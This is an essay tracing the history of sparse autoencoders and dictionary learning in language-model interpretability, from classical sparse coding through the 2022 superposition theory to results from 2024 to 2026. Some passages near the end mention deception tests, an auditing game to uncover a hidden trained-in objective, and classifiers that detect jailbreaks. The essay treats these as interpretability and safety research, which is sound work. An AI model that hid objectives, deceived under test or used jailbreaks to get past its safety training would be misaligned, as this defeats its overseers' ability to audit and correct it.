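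Other classical algorithms turned out to scale better than their reputation suggested. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapted K-SVD to millions of vectors with thousands of dimensions and cut its running time "from weeks to minutes". Previous versions had handled only tens of thousands of vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

Valentin and colleagues found the coefficients by *matching pursuit*, which picks the direction with the largest inner product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. The slow part is recomputing the inner products after each subtraction. They calculated the inner products between all pairs of directions in advance, so that each update became a vector addition. They also changed the dictionary step, which normally revises one direction at a time, so that many processors each revise a different direction and then share the results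 before starting on the next batch.

Valentin and colleagues tested the dictionaries on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and got results competitive with sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. They conclude that autoencoders find good solutions and that classical methods can reach the required size. Their precomputed inner products are similar to an optimisation they cite from a 1997 paper, so at least that part of the speed-up did not depend on a recent discovery. It seems more likely that K-SVD was not sped up earlier because nobody had needed it at this size.

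Millions of vectors is still a thousand times fewer than Anthropic used, and the older methods still have a reputation for needing too much computation. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) says that K-SVD and matching pursuit may need a lot of computation to find codes for new inputs. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), which uses dictionaries to compress the vectors that a language model stores while it runs, calls K-SVD and MOD "often prohibitively expensive" at this scale. It instead finds the codes with a sparse-coding procedure and trains only the dictionary by gradient descent.

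Learning a large dictionary may also require a lot of data. Valentin and colleagues cite a 2016 theoretical result by Alexander Jung and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the number of vectors needed to identify a dictionary grows at least with the square of its size. Going from 4,096 features to 131,072 would multiply that minimum by about a thousand. This favours the autoencoder for large dictionaries, but a researcher can avoid the problem by learning a small one.

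### Can a dictionary find too much?

Anthropic worried that a method that is "too strong" might find features that aren't the model's own. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, and a language model certainly doesn't solve such a problem at every layer, so a powerful solver might recover information that is in the activations but that the model cannot use. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, much like an MLP layer, so Bricken and colleagues expected it to separate features about as well as the model can. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still gives this reason for restricting the encoder.

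Because of this restriction, the encoder's codes fall short of the best possible ones, and the difference is called the *amortisation gap*. An encoder is "amortised" because it learns one general rule for computing codes and applies it to every input, instead of solving each case separately. O'Neill and Klindt proved that this gap is unavoidable. Their proof relies on the encoder's linear map, which can produce thousands of outputs from a much shorter vector, so the outputs can't vary independently. Applying a nonlinear function to each output separately cannot fully correct this.

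They also compared sparse coding with the autoencoder on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from sparse coding matched the true ones over 10% better than the autoencoder's, and sparse coding's dictionary was about 10% better. Sparse coding kept its advantage in nearly all the other settings they tried.

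*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference in ability could be. With a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, an iterative solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. Both numbers leave out unknown constants. If those constants are ignored, a typical transformer, with around 4,096 dimensions, has enough for the solver and far too few for the linear readout.

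Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that this favors iterative solvers, because simpler methods would miss concepts present in the activations. But the same numbers also make Anthropic's worry more concrete. If later parts of the model read the activations with roughly linear operations, a solver could recover concepts that those parts cannot.

O'Neill and Klindt think the restriction is too cautious, because a transformer builds its activations through many attention and MLP layers and so may be able to compute more than a single layer can. They tested this on GPT-2 by adding a hidden layer to the autoencoder's encoder. The error fell from 6.2% to 5.1% with about the same number of active features. GPT-4 then described 200 random features from each version and used its descriptions to predict which new examples would activate them. It did about equally well for both.

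This is some evidence that a stronger encoder doesn't make features harder to understand. It is little evidence of whether GPT-2 uses them, since a feature can be easy to describe without affecting the model's predictions. The GPT-2 experiment also didn't include classical sparse coding, the kind of method Anthropic had rejected.

More recent studies disagree about how much the encoder matters. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data in which certain features never appeared together, then tested them on those combinations. The autoencoders failed, and replacing their encoders with FISTA did not fix this, because many of the dictionary directions were wrong. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly. Classical dictionary learning found better directions in small problems but also failed in large ones.

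*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by contrast, attributes most of the problem to the encoder in two larger language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing the encoder with a form of matching pursuit, while leaving the dictionary unchanged, recovered noticeably more of the models' performance. The two results do not directly contradict each other. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well the reconstructions preserve a model's predictions, which even wrong directions can do. The other result measures whether the directions are true, which is possible only with artificial data.

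Better algorithms may well produce better dictionaries, but a lack of algorithms cannot explain the delay. FISTA worked well enough on BERT, and the autoencoder that most researchers adopted in 2023 was already twelve years old.

### Judging thousands of features

The case that a resource was missing is strongest for tests. A researcher who trains many dictionaries needs to compare them, but each can contain thousands of features, and reading through 4,096 features at two minutes each takes 137 hours. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI's method for scoring neurons followed in May, and Cunningham applied it to dictionary features two months later. This timing fits a lack of tests better than it fits the other explanations.

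However, comparing dictionaries requires only a random sample of features. A sample of 150 gives the share of readable features to within about 8 percentage points, much less than the differences in question. Cunningham and colleagues scored only 150 features for each method and layer, and O'Neill and Klindt scored 200 per autoencoder.

Researchers had already collected human judgments on this scale. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues collected 5,400 answers from paid workers for their intrusion tests. Judging a feature in a language model takes longer than judging a list of five words, because the rater has to read passages. But Anthropic's researchers had done this for 600 neurons in their 2022 SoLU study, which comes to between 10 and 20 hours of work.

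Bricken and colleagues had a capable language model available, but they wrote that they still had no measure they trusted more than human judgment. They rated only a small sample by hand because the work was slow. Automated scoring let them test many more, but it was mainly a substitute for human labour and could be expensive. They estimated that using a language model to simulate a layer with 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

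They did not rely on automated scores to improve their method either. While developing it, they read features by hand, measured the reconstruction error, checked the autoencoder on artificial data, and counted how often each feature was active. They found the counts especially useful, because features active on fewer than about one token in a million were almost never interpretable, while nearly all of the more common ones were. They had also hoped that a single number from information theory would identify the best dictionary, but it didn't generally match their impression of which features were interpretable.

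Bricken and colleagues got some of their best evidence from very simple programs. To check the feature for Arabic script, they used the standard ranges of character codes to estimate how likely a piece of text was to be Arabic, and found a correlation of 0.74 between this estimate and the feature's activity. For a feature that responded to DNA sequences, they modelled DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and the correlation was 0.8. The correlation for the main base64 feature was only 0.38, mostly because the program also counted hexadecimal strings, which had their own feature. Researchers could have written these programs in any year since language models began to process such text. However, the programs suit only features with a simple definition, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these features because they were easy to analyse.

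Testing whether a model uses a feature doesn't require GPT-4. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had already changed a language model's activations and measured the effect on its predictions. For activation patching, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues took their task, predicting who receives a snack from Alice, from a November 2022 paper, and used an algorithm from 2023 to choose which features to replace. The newer task and algorithm made the experiment neater, but researchers could have used an older task, such as matching verbs to their subjects, and replaced the features in order of how much each one changed the output.

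### A modest version in 2019

A modest study became possible in February 2019, when the release of the smallest GPT-2 met the last requirement, a public language model that predicts the next word. A group could then have recorded activations from one layer on a few hundred million tokens, trained an autoencoder with several thousand features, and had people rate 200 of those features alongside single dimensions, without knowing which were which. It could also have removed the best features and measured the change in GPT-2's predictions. By the estimates above, the computing would have taken less than a day per dictionary on one consumer graphics card, and the ratings would have taken a few days of work.

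A group willing to study BERT could have started a few months earlier, and one willing to train its own small transformer could have started in 2017 or 2018. Anthropic's version, with billions of vectors from varied text, would have been practical by 2021. Of these resources, only automated scoring appeared just before the 2023 work, and it saved time rather than making the work possible.

A first attempt in 2019 might well have failed. Conjecture had all of these resources except automated scoring in December 2022, and its first dictionaries for a language model gave inconclusive results because of faults in the training. Dead units, which stop responding during training, were still a problem in 2024, when they made up 71% of O'Neill and Klindt's GPT-2 autoencoder by the end of training. A group in 2019 would have had to care enough about the result to spend months looking for such faults.

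## Whether the 2022 theory was the enabling step

Researchers could have trained a modest dictionary for GPT-2 in 2019, but those who most wanted to reverse engineer networks seem to have begun training sparse autoencoders only around September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* came out. This timing suggests that the paper's theory was an *enabling step*, a result without which the next step would not have come for a long time. That description covers at least three claims, and each needs different evidence.

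| Claim about the theory | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It was technically necessary | A part of the 2023 method that nobody could have worked out without it | A readable dictionary that somebody learned from a network without it |
| It gave researchers their motive | Groups that started soon after it and because of it | Groups with the same motive earlier, or a project that would have started anyway |
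| It drew attention and people | More researchers on the problem, including newcomers | Growth of the field for unrelated reasons |

### Technical necessity

The 2022 theory of superposition was not the enabling step. Yun and her co-authors had learned readable directions from BERT in 2021, using standard algorithms and without the theory. Elhage and colleagues, who published the theory, write that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and that assuming something like it had already helped researchers find interpretable structure. They describe their main contribution to interpretability as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in a neural network.

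The 2023 dictionary work did not depend on the strongest form of the theory either. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description that researchers apply afterwards. They do think that finding similar features in two separately trained models counts in favour of the features being real. They looked for a sparse code partly because of an old hypothesis that many hidden causes of natural data are sparse. Superposition gave them a reason to use more directions than the layer has neurons, but Faruqui and his co-authors had used ten directions per dimension in 2015 simply because it worked well.

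Sparse decomposition was also spreading by a separate route. In the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a Harvard group describes using deep learning to split recordings of brain activity into interpretable parts. The group notes that sparse autoencoders became popular for language models after this work. Because the data came from brains, the work is only weak evidence about when anyone would have tried the tools on a language model, but it shows again that the tools did not come from the 2022 theory.

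### Motive

Researchers' stated reasons support the claim about motive. Conjecture's December 2022 report opens with Anthropic's evidence for superposition and gives it as the reason to look for a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues argue in the same order, from polysemantic neurons to superposition and then to dictionary learning.

Introductions aren't very good evidence of why a project began, since authors choose the clearest argument for what they ended up doing. In the 2022 paper, for example, Elhage and colleagues mention that they originally took up superposition to understand the clean, readable neurons in larger models. A reader of the 2023 papers is unlikely to remember the work as having started that way.

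Timing is better evidence, and the most useful document on it is a comment by Tristan Hume under the Conjecture post. Hume, who co-wrote both *Toy Models* and Anthropic's October 2023 paper, said that Anthropic had recently been "working on very similar things", including training autoencoders to find sparse codes for activations. His team had tested the autoencoders on artificial data and on one-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. They used a score much like Conjecture's to measure how well an autoencoder recovered the true directions.

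Both groups had also struggled to identify the right dictionary size for real data. On artificial data, Anthropic saw a clear bend in the loss at the right size, but Hume reported that Anthropic had not found one on real data. He called this one of the important unsolved problems.

His comment probably dates from December 2022 or soon after, because in other replies under the post Sharkey was still discussing what to try in the next experiments, which his team ran in January and February 2023. If so, two groups were training sparse autoencoders within about three months of *Toy Models*, and Anthropic had begun before it read Conjecture's results.

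This also answers a question Robert Huben left open. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, he wrote that Anthropic and his own team had both followed the lead of the Conjecture post, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Going by Hume's comment, Anthropic may have picked up details from the post, but not the basic idea. One such detail may be dead units, which Hume said his team had not looked at as a sign of dictionary size. By October 2023 Anthropic was replacing them during training, though it might well have run into the problem without Conjecture's help.

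#### Two groups with different reasons to start

It is hard to tell whether the theory caused Anthropic's dictionary work. The team already suspected superposition, had failed to make progress on MLP layers, and had published a partly successful attempt to make neurons readable in June 2022. Those difficulties could have led it to both the toy models and dictionaries, in which case the dictionary project might have started even if nobody had trained a toy model.

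Conjecture's work is a clearer case of the theory's influence. Conjecture was a different organisation, and within three months it set out to solve a problem that Elhage and colleagues had listed in "Toy Models of Superposition". Its researchers' choice of project in the autumn of 2022 would be hard to explain without that paper.

Concern for AI safety had made the problem attractive to the Conjecture team, but it also became a reason to drop it. After inconclusive results on a language model, the team openly asked whether it should continue. It feared that extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model, which would make the method useless for the systems that worried it most. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, which accompanied the results from January and February, the team said it had not had much time for the project since the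 first post.

#### What the 2021 dictionary fails to explain

The 2021 BERT dictionary is evidence against the theory's importance, because it shows that researchers could use the method without the theory. But the 2021 paper did not start a sustained effort like the one in 2023, when several groups corrected each other's mistakes, and it is this effort that needs explaining.

Three publications came close to starting one:

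| Publication | Superposition as a reason | Dictionary learned from a network | Read by circuits researchers | What followed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Yes, as a hypothesis | No | Yes | No published dictionary from that group |
| The BERT dictionary, March 2021 | No | Yes | Few, if any | Coverage in language processing |
| *Toy Models*, September 2022 | Yes, with a demonstration | No | Yes | Two groups training sparse autoencoders, then a third |

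*Zoom In* and *Toy Models* are the best papers to compare, because Chris Olah helped to write both and they reached similar readers. If the hypothesis alone had been enough, work on dictionaries should have started after *Zoom In* in 2020. *Toy Models* added a demonstration in networks whose features were known, a statement that finding the directions was a sparse coding problem, and a list of what made that problem hard. These additions are the best candidates for what prompted the work on dictionaries.

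However, the theory wasn't the only thing that changed between 2020 and 2022. The circuits group also moved from image networks, where many neurons were readable, to language models, where few were, which increased its need for another method.

The history may also have been less continuous than it looks. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) traces the method through Olshausen and Field, Faruqui, Goh, Arora and the BERT dictionary. This is a fair account of similar earlier work, but it doesn't show that the people who started in 2022 learned the idea from that work. The first preprint of *Toy Models* cited only Olshausen and Field from that list.

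### Attention and people

Superposition almost certainly had the attention of leading interpretability researchers by 2023. In July 2024, Olah recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a year earlier he would have named it as the most important open problem in the field. He did not estimate what the 2022 paper had changed, and he had described superposition as a challenge long before.

Mostly new people did the work. The October 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues has 24 authors, six of whom had also co-written *Toy Models*. None of the five marked as core contributors had. Cunningham's team came from outside Anthropic. Its members listed affiliations with EleutherAI, an open research group, with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and with two other small organisations.

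Among forum posts that link to the Conjecture report, the first replication appeared on 2 June 2023, almost six months after the report. Between then and 23 September, at least eight posts about sparse autoencoders linked to it, including two replications. The theory and a simple method were therefore available to the relevant readers for months before anyone outside the original two groups published an attempt to repeat the work.

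#### The size of the field

That gap suggests a rival explanation, which is that interpretability had too few researchers to try every promising idea. Suppose there are n researchers, and each has a chance p of starting a serious dictionary project in a given year. If they decide independently, the average wait for the first project is about

1/(np) years

If 20 researchers each have a 2% chance per year of starting a project, the expected wait for the first one is two and a half years. Increasing the number of researchers to 100 shortens the wait to six months, and so does increasing each researcher's chance to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't tell from the date of the first project alone whether the theory made each researcher more likely to start one or the field had more researchers.

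The three months after September 2022 are more informative, because the number of interpretability researchers can't have grown fivefold in that time. Conjecture's quick start is therefore evidence of a change in p. Growth in the number of researchers is a better explanation for the summer of 2023. Public interest in AI had risen sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and training programmes were bringing newcomers into safety research, some of whom would have needed a project even if nobody had written about superposition.

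The field's small size also explains why progress was slow between those two periods. Conjecture's team had three people with other work to do, and a mistake in the penalty misled their search for the right settings. In a larger field, somebody would probably have found that mistake sooner.

#### Researchers who already knew sparse coding

Another possibility is that too few interpretability researchers knew neuroscience. Sharkey has since named sparse coding as one of several ideas from computational neuroscience that might have saved interpretability researchers time if more of them had known about them when they were needed.

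The careers of those involved fit this well. Bruno Olshausen and Yubei Chen brought sparse coding to BERT. Beren Millidge of Conjecture had worked in computational neuroscience. Bricken's Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), presents sparsity as something brains and AI have in common. One chapter connects the attention mechanism of transformers to Sparse Distributed Memory, an older theory of human memory. Another, based on work with Olshausen and others, shows that adding noise during training leads a network to develop sparse codes. The last of the four main chapters is the 2023 dictionary paper, whose second author, Adly Templeton, had used sparse coding on word vectors in 2020.

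Bricken had been working on sparse representations since at least 2021 for reasons unrelated to *Toy Models*. Even without that paper, someone with his background might have proposed a sparse code for a language model after seeing how poorly its neurons served as units of meaning.

But expertise had been available earlier and had not led to sparse dictionary learning on language models. Goh and Olshausen were both close to the circuits group in 2020, and the group kept interpreting individual neurons. Training in neuroscience made the work easier, but these researchers also needed a reason to stop relying on neurons. By late 2022 they had two: the poor results on language models and the theory that explained those results.

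### Sharkey's estimate

Sharkey is one of the few people involved who have quantified how much any one publication mattered. In a comment written after both 2023 papers had appeared, he estimated that the Conjecture report had probably advanced the superposition agenda by 0.1 to 4 months, which he considered a success.

Without the report, the field would have reached its October 2023 state three days later at the low end of the estimate, and in February 2024 at the high end. Sharkey also saw a benefit in two teams using the method at once on different problems. He took this as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, which had drawn criticism.

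Sharkey compared the real history with one that lacked his report but still had *Toy Models* and Anthropic's own autoencoders, and in which Anthropic carried on much as before. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how inevitable the whole development was. Without the theory, both groups' projects might not have happened, so the loss could have been much larger than his figure.

Sharkey's small estimate of how much the report sped up the work is compatible with opposite views of the theory's importance. If the theory prompted both groups to start, either could have dropped out without much delay. The same is true if several people were about to have the idea for other reasons. Choosing between these views requires knowing what Anthropic would have done without the toy models, which Sharkey was not trying to determine.

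The estimate has limits even as a measure of the report alone. It is an author's judgment of his own work, although he put the low end of the range near zero. It also averages over groups that the report affected very differently. Anthropic had a parallel project, whereas Cunningham and colleagues built directly on the report under Sharkey's supervision. Without the report, their project would probably have begun later or not at all.

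### Patterns of late discovery

Historians and sociologists of science have described several ways in which a discovery can come late, or come to several people at once.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several scientists normally make the same discovery independently. He called these cases *multiples*, and he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them. Merton thought that many discoveries with a single discoverer would also have been multiples if other scientists had not stopped their work after seeing the result in print. On this view, a discovery depends mainly on the state of knowledge, not on any one person.

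Anthropic and Conjecture arrived at nearly the same autoencoder and the same kind of test. Merton's inference from multiple discovery assumes that the groups worked independently, but these two had both read *Toy Models* and were in contact. The Conjecture team thanked Bricken for comments on its report and tested his idea of training with noise, which recovered the true directions slightly less well than the L1 penalty did. The groups' agreement is good evidence that the next step was obvious to a reader of *Toy Models*, but much weaker evidence that it was obvious to everyone else by 2022.

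A *premature* discovery comes too early for other scientists to use. Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist, defined it in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) as one whose implications nobody can connect to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His example was Oswald Avery's finding in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary traits. Many biologists thought DNA was too repetitive to carry hereditary information, so they did not know what to do with the result.

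The BERT dictionary does not fit this definition. Sparse coding was well established, and *Zoom In* had already suggested that networks store more features than they have neurons. A circuits researcher who read both papers could have gone directly to the idea that the directions in the dictionary might be the features that the neurons mix together. The more likely obstacle was that few people read both.

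Qing Ke and three co-authors studied delayed recognition statistically in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015). A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that attracts little notice for a long time and then a great deal. They scored each paper by drawing a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, then adding up how far it fell below the line:

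B = Σ [c₀ + (c_T − c₀)t/T − c_t] / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations t years after publication, T is the peak year, and the sum runs from 0 to T. B rises steeply the longer a paper goes uncited before its peak. Suppose a paper has no citations until year 3, when it has 30. The line passes through 10 and 20 in years 1 and 2, so B is 30. If the 30 citations arrive in year 30 instead, B is 435.

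By this standard, neither of the main candidates is a sleeping beauty. Olshausen and Field's work was famous in neuroscience long before 2023, and similar work on a larger scale followed the BERT dictionary after only two and a half years. Ke's finding that many sleeping beauties gained recognition outside their original discipline does seem relevant, though, because sparse coding also had to move between fields.

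The delay best fits a pattern that the economist Alex Tabarrok described in a 2010 blog post, *Ideas Behind Their Time*. He meant ideas that people could have had much earlier because everything needed for them already existed. One of his examples was experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have invented.

Sparse autoencoders on language models were behind their time in this sense, but by about two and a half years rather than the decades between 1996 and 2023. The algorithms were old, but a suitable public language model arrived only in February 2019, and circuits researchers published their reason for doubting some neurons in March 2020. They then had what they needed to start, but began in the second half of 2022. Merton's pattern describes what happened next, when one paper made the idea obvious to several readers at once.

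### No toy models in 2022

How much the 2022 theory mattered depends on when work about as convincing as the two papers of autumn 2023 would have appeared without it. Such work would need to produce readable dictionaries for a language model and include both comparisons and edits to activations.

If Anthropic had run the *Toy Models* experiments but kept them private, its dictionary project would probably have continued, and the paper of October 2023 would have come out on time or a few months late. The main loss would have been outside the company, because Conjecture started from *Toy Models* and Cunningham's team started from Conjecture's work.

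If nobody had run the experiments, Anthropic would have kept trying to build networks with readable neurons. Bricken and colleagues gave up that approach only when their experiments showed that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. They could have discovered this without a toy model. OpenAI's automated scores, published in May 2023, would also have shown that most neurons in GPT-2 are hard to describe.

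Anthropic took between ten and thirteen months to get from its early work on autoencoders to its paper, if that work began between the publication of *Toy Models* and the Conjecture post. Adding a similar period to different starting dates gives a rough range:

- **Early 2024**, if someone who knew sparse coding, such as Bricken or Templeton, had persuaded the team to try it in early 2023.
- **The second half of 2024**, if the team had turned to dictionaries in the second half of 2023, after giving up on readable neurons.
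- **Late 2025**, if it had moved to some other problem first and an outside group had needed to start from nothing.

The middle date seems the most likely, which would mean the theory brought the work forward by about a year. This estimate depends most on the assumption that the failure to produce readable neurons would have led Anthropic to dictionaries. The team might instead have studied whole layers, or trained probes for the properties that mattered most for safety, and the delay could then have been longer. A ten-year delay seems much less likely, because many people in and around the field already knew sparse coding.

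### The BERT paper noticed in 2021

In the other counterfactual, the theory still appears in 2022, but Olah's group comes across the BERT dictionary paper in the spring of 2021, soon after the preprint, and takes it seriously.

If the group had started by the summer of 2021 and needed about a year, it could have had convincing results in mid-2022, about sixteen months earlier than it did and before *Toy Models* appeared. It would have had no automated scores, but it could have rated features by hand, as it did neurons in its SoLU study that year. It would also have had more to discover about training, without a report from Conjecture to compare with its own results.

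At the other extreme, reading the paper might have changed nothing, and the date would still be October 2023. This is plausible because the BERT dictionary covered the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that interested the circuits group, and the paper presented no evidence that BERT used the dictionary's directions. The group's first transformers also had no MLP layers, so the group had no immediate need for a dictionary.

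A reasonable middle estimate is that the work would have come about six months earlier, in the spring of 2023, but this averages two very different outcomes. Either the paper would have prompted a project and brought the work forward by about a year, or the group would have treated it only as related work and gained no time.

Which of these is more likely depends mainly on whether the group would have recognised the BERT factors as the features that superposition hides. The later revision of *Toy Models* is some evidence that it would have, because the revised text presents dictionary learning as more promising and cites the earlier attempts. There is also evidence against this, since Goh's 2016 proposal had not led the group to try the method.

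## What an earlier start would have gained, judged by results from 2024 to 2026

If researchers had started learning dictionaries for language models a few years earlier, they would also have found out earlier how useful the dictionaries were. In October 2023 it was still unclear whether the method would work on models much larger than the small ones tested that year. Two companies showed within eight months that it did. Evidence of usefulness took longer to gather, and much of it was disappointing.

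### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

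Many of these features were more abstract than any in the 2023 dictionaries. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers fixed this feature at five times its usual maximum and prompted the model for what a program that multiplies 1 by 2 would print. The model output 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

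Examining individual neurons would not have revealed most of these features. Templeton and colleagues sampled features from the smallest dictionary and found that 82% of them had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest one were dead, which left some 12 million working ones. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. How often a concept occurred in the text mainly determined whether it had its own feature. A concept had about an even chance of having one when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working features. For an even chance of a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would therefore need about a billion working features. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding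 every feature would take much more computation than training the model had, which they called untenable. In 2022, the method had appealed to people who cared about safety mainly because it might produce a complete list of a model's features.

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which reported 16 million features learned for GPT-4 from 40 billion tokens. The most important change was a return to Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse design of 2013, which avoids the shrinkage of an L1 penalty and gave more accurate reconstructions at the same sparsity. The team also started the encoder as a copy of the dictionary and trained dead units on what the active units failed to reconstruct. With these two changes only 7% of the units were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without them. Gabriel Goh, who had proposed sparse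 coding for activations in 2016, was a co-author.

Gao and colleagues also found a more accurate way to report how much a dictionary misses. Their dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual comparison with zeroed activations, but GPT-4 with the reconstructions inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

### Results that needed a dictionary

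An earlier start would have gained little where researchers could have got the same results just as easily with other methods. Steering a model, as with the addition feature, is a doubtful case because other steering methods already existed. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with directions they made by subtracting the model's activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most, and most of them failed to steer the model. However, they used only the handful of examples that had been enough to find a feature. A researcher who tested such directions in 2023 reported that the difference between class averages worked very well for steering, so the number of examples may matter a great deal.

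Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Templeton and colleagues report that a feature for internal conflict activated in one of their deception tests, and that they might not have thought to train a probe for it.

Tracing a computation step by step depends on dictionaries most directly, because the steps have to be interpretable. The addition feature, for example, was among the ten that contributed most to Claude's output when it ran code containing an addition function. In 2025 Anthropic extended this kind of analysis with *cross-layer transcoders*, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to predict the MLP layers' outputs to the residual stream. Researchers can then graph which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Without learned features, the graph would have had to connect polysemantic neurons.

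Model audits are weaker evidence that an earlier start would have helped. Sam Marks of Anthropic helped run an "auditing game" in 2025, in which teams tried to identify an undisclosed objective that had been trained into a model. Dictionary features were useful for this, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good alternative.

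Marks reports a similar disappointment with one of his own earlier successes. His team had a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The team reduced this reliance by switching off features that seemed to be about gender, without using any examples in which gender didn't predict profession. Deleting gendered words from the text then turned out to work well too. Marks still thinks switching off features could help with problems that have no such shortcut.

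### High scores for untrained models

The 2023 papers and many later ones used automated interpretability scores as evidence that their dictionaries were good. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores show that a dictionary has captured something the model learned.

They trained k-sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word was represented differently each time it occurred.

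For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage showed where the feature was active. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, its judgments were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained one, but little better than guessing for the control. Scores for trained and random models differed more at 70 million parameters, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

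A short calculation shows how an untrained network could have readable features. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum, x = Da, and the next layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = (WD)a

which has the same sparse code a and a different dictionary, WD. If the vectors for the input tokens already have a sparse structure, random layers can pass it on. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, and in Heap and colleagues' small experiments a random network seemed to make its input look sparser still. They leave open which effect matters more.

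The finding doesn't mean that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing meaningful, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The scores did not reflect this difference. All the models came from one family, and the finding concerns average scores rather than any particular feature.

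Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 check on its one-layer model as a case in which automated scores distinguished the trained model from the random one, but the random model had scored higher.

### Dictionaries against simple probes

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In an earlier progress update, the team had said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

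In a post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described trying to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Some requests came with a *jailbreak*, text meant to get a model past its safety training. Others merely looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used jailbreaks and harmful-looking requests of kinds that had not appeared in training. The team expected a classifier based on a few dictionary features to work better on these than an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation and so has more room to learn accidental patterns.

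The probe did better than the dictionary features, scoring about 0.999 on the new kinds of request, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A classifier using around 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

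Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wide range of datasets. They had looked for conditions that would favour dictionaries, such as scarce or badly labelled data. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly vanished once they had worked hard on the comparison method.

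Dictionaries helped the DeepMind team find a fault in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so Smith and colleagues note that the comparison was slightly unfair to dictionaries. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such faults without a dictionary, by reading the text that most strongly activated a probe.

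In replies to the post, Tom McGrath objected that unsupervised methods, which need no labels, are the only way to learn something really new about a model, and that a test with a concept chosen in advance does not measure this. Marks argued that the experiment did not test dictionaries at all, because even a complete and perfectly readable dictionary might not produce better classifiers. Marks saw no strong reason why a classifier that depends on a few concepts should generalise better than one that depends on many. Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, answered that his view also rested on the failure of other applications, several known defects in dictionaries, and the fact that the successes so far seemed niche or contrived. He thought a method as good as people had hoped would have produced convincing uses by then.

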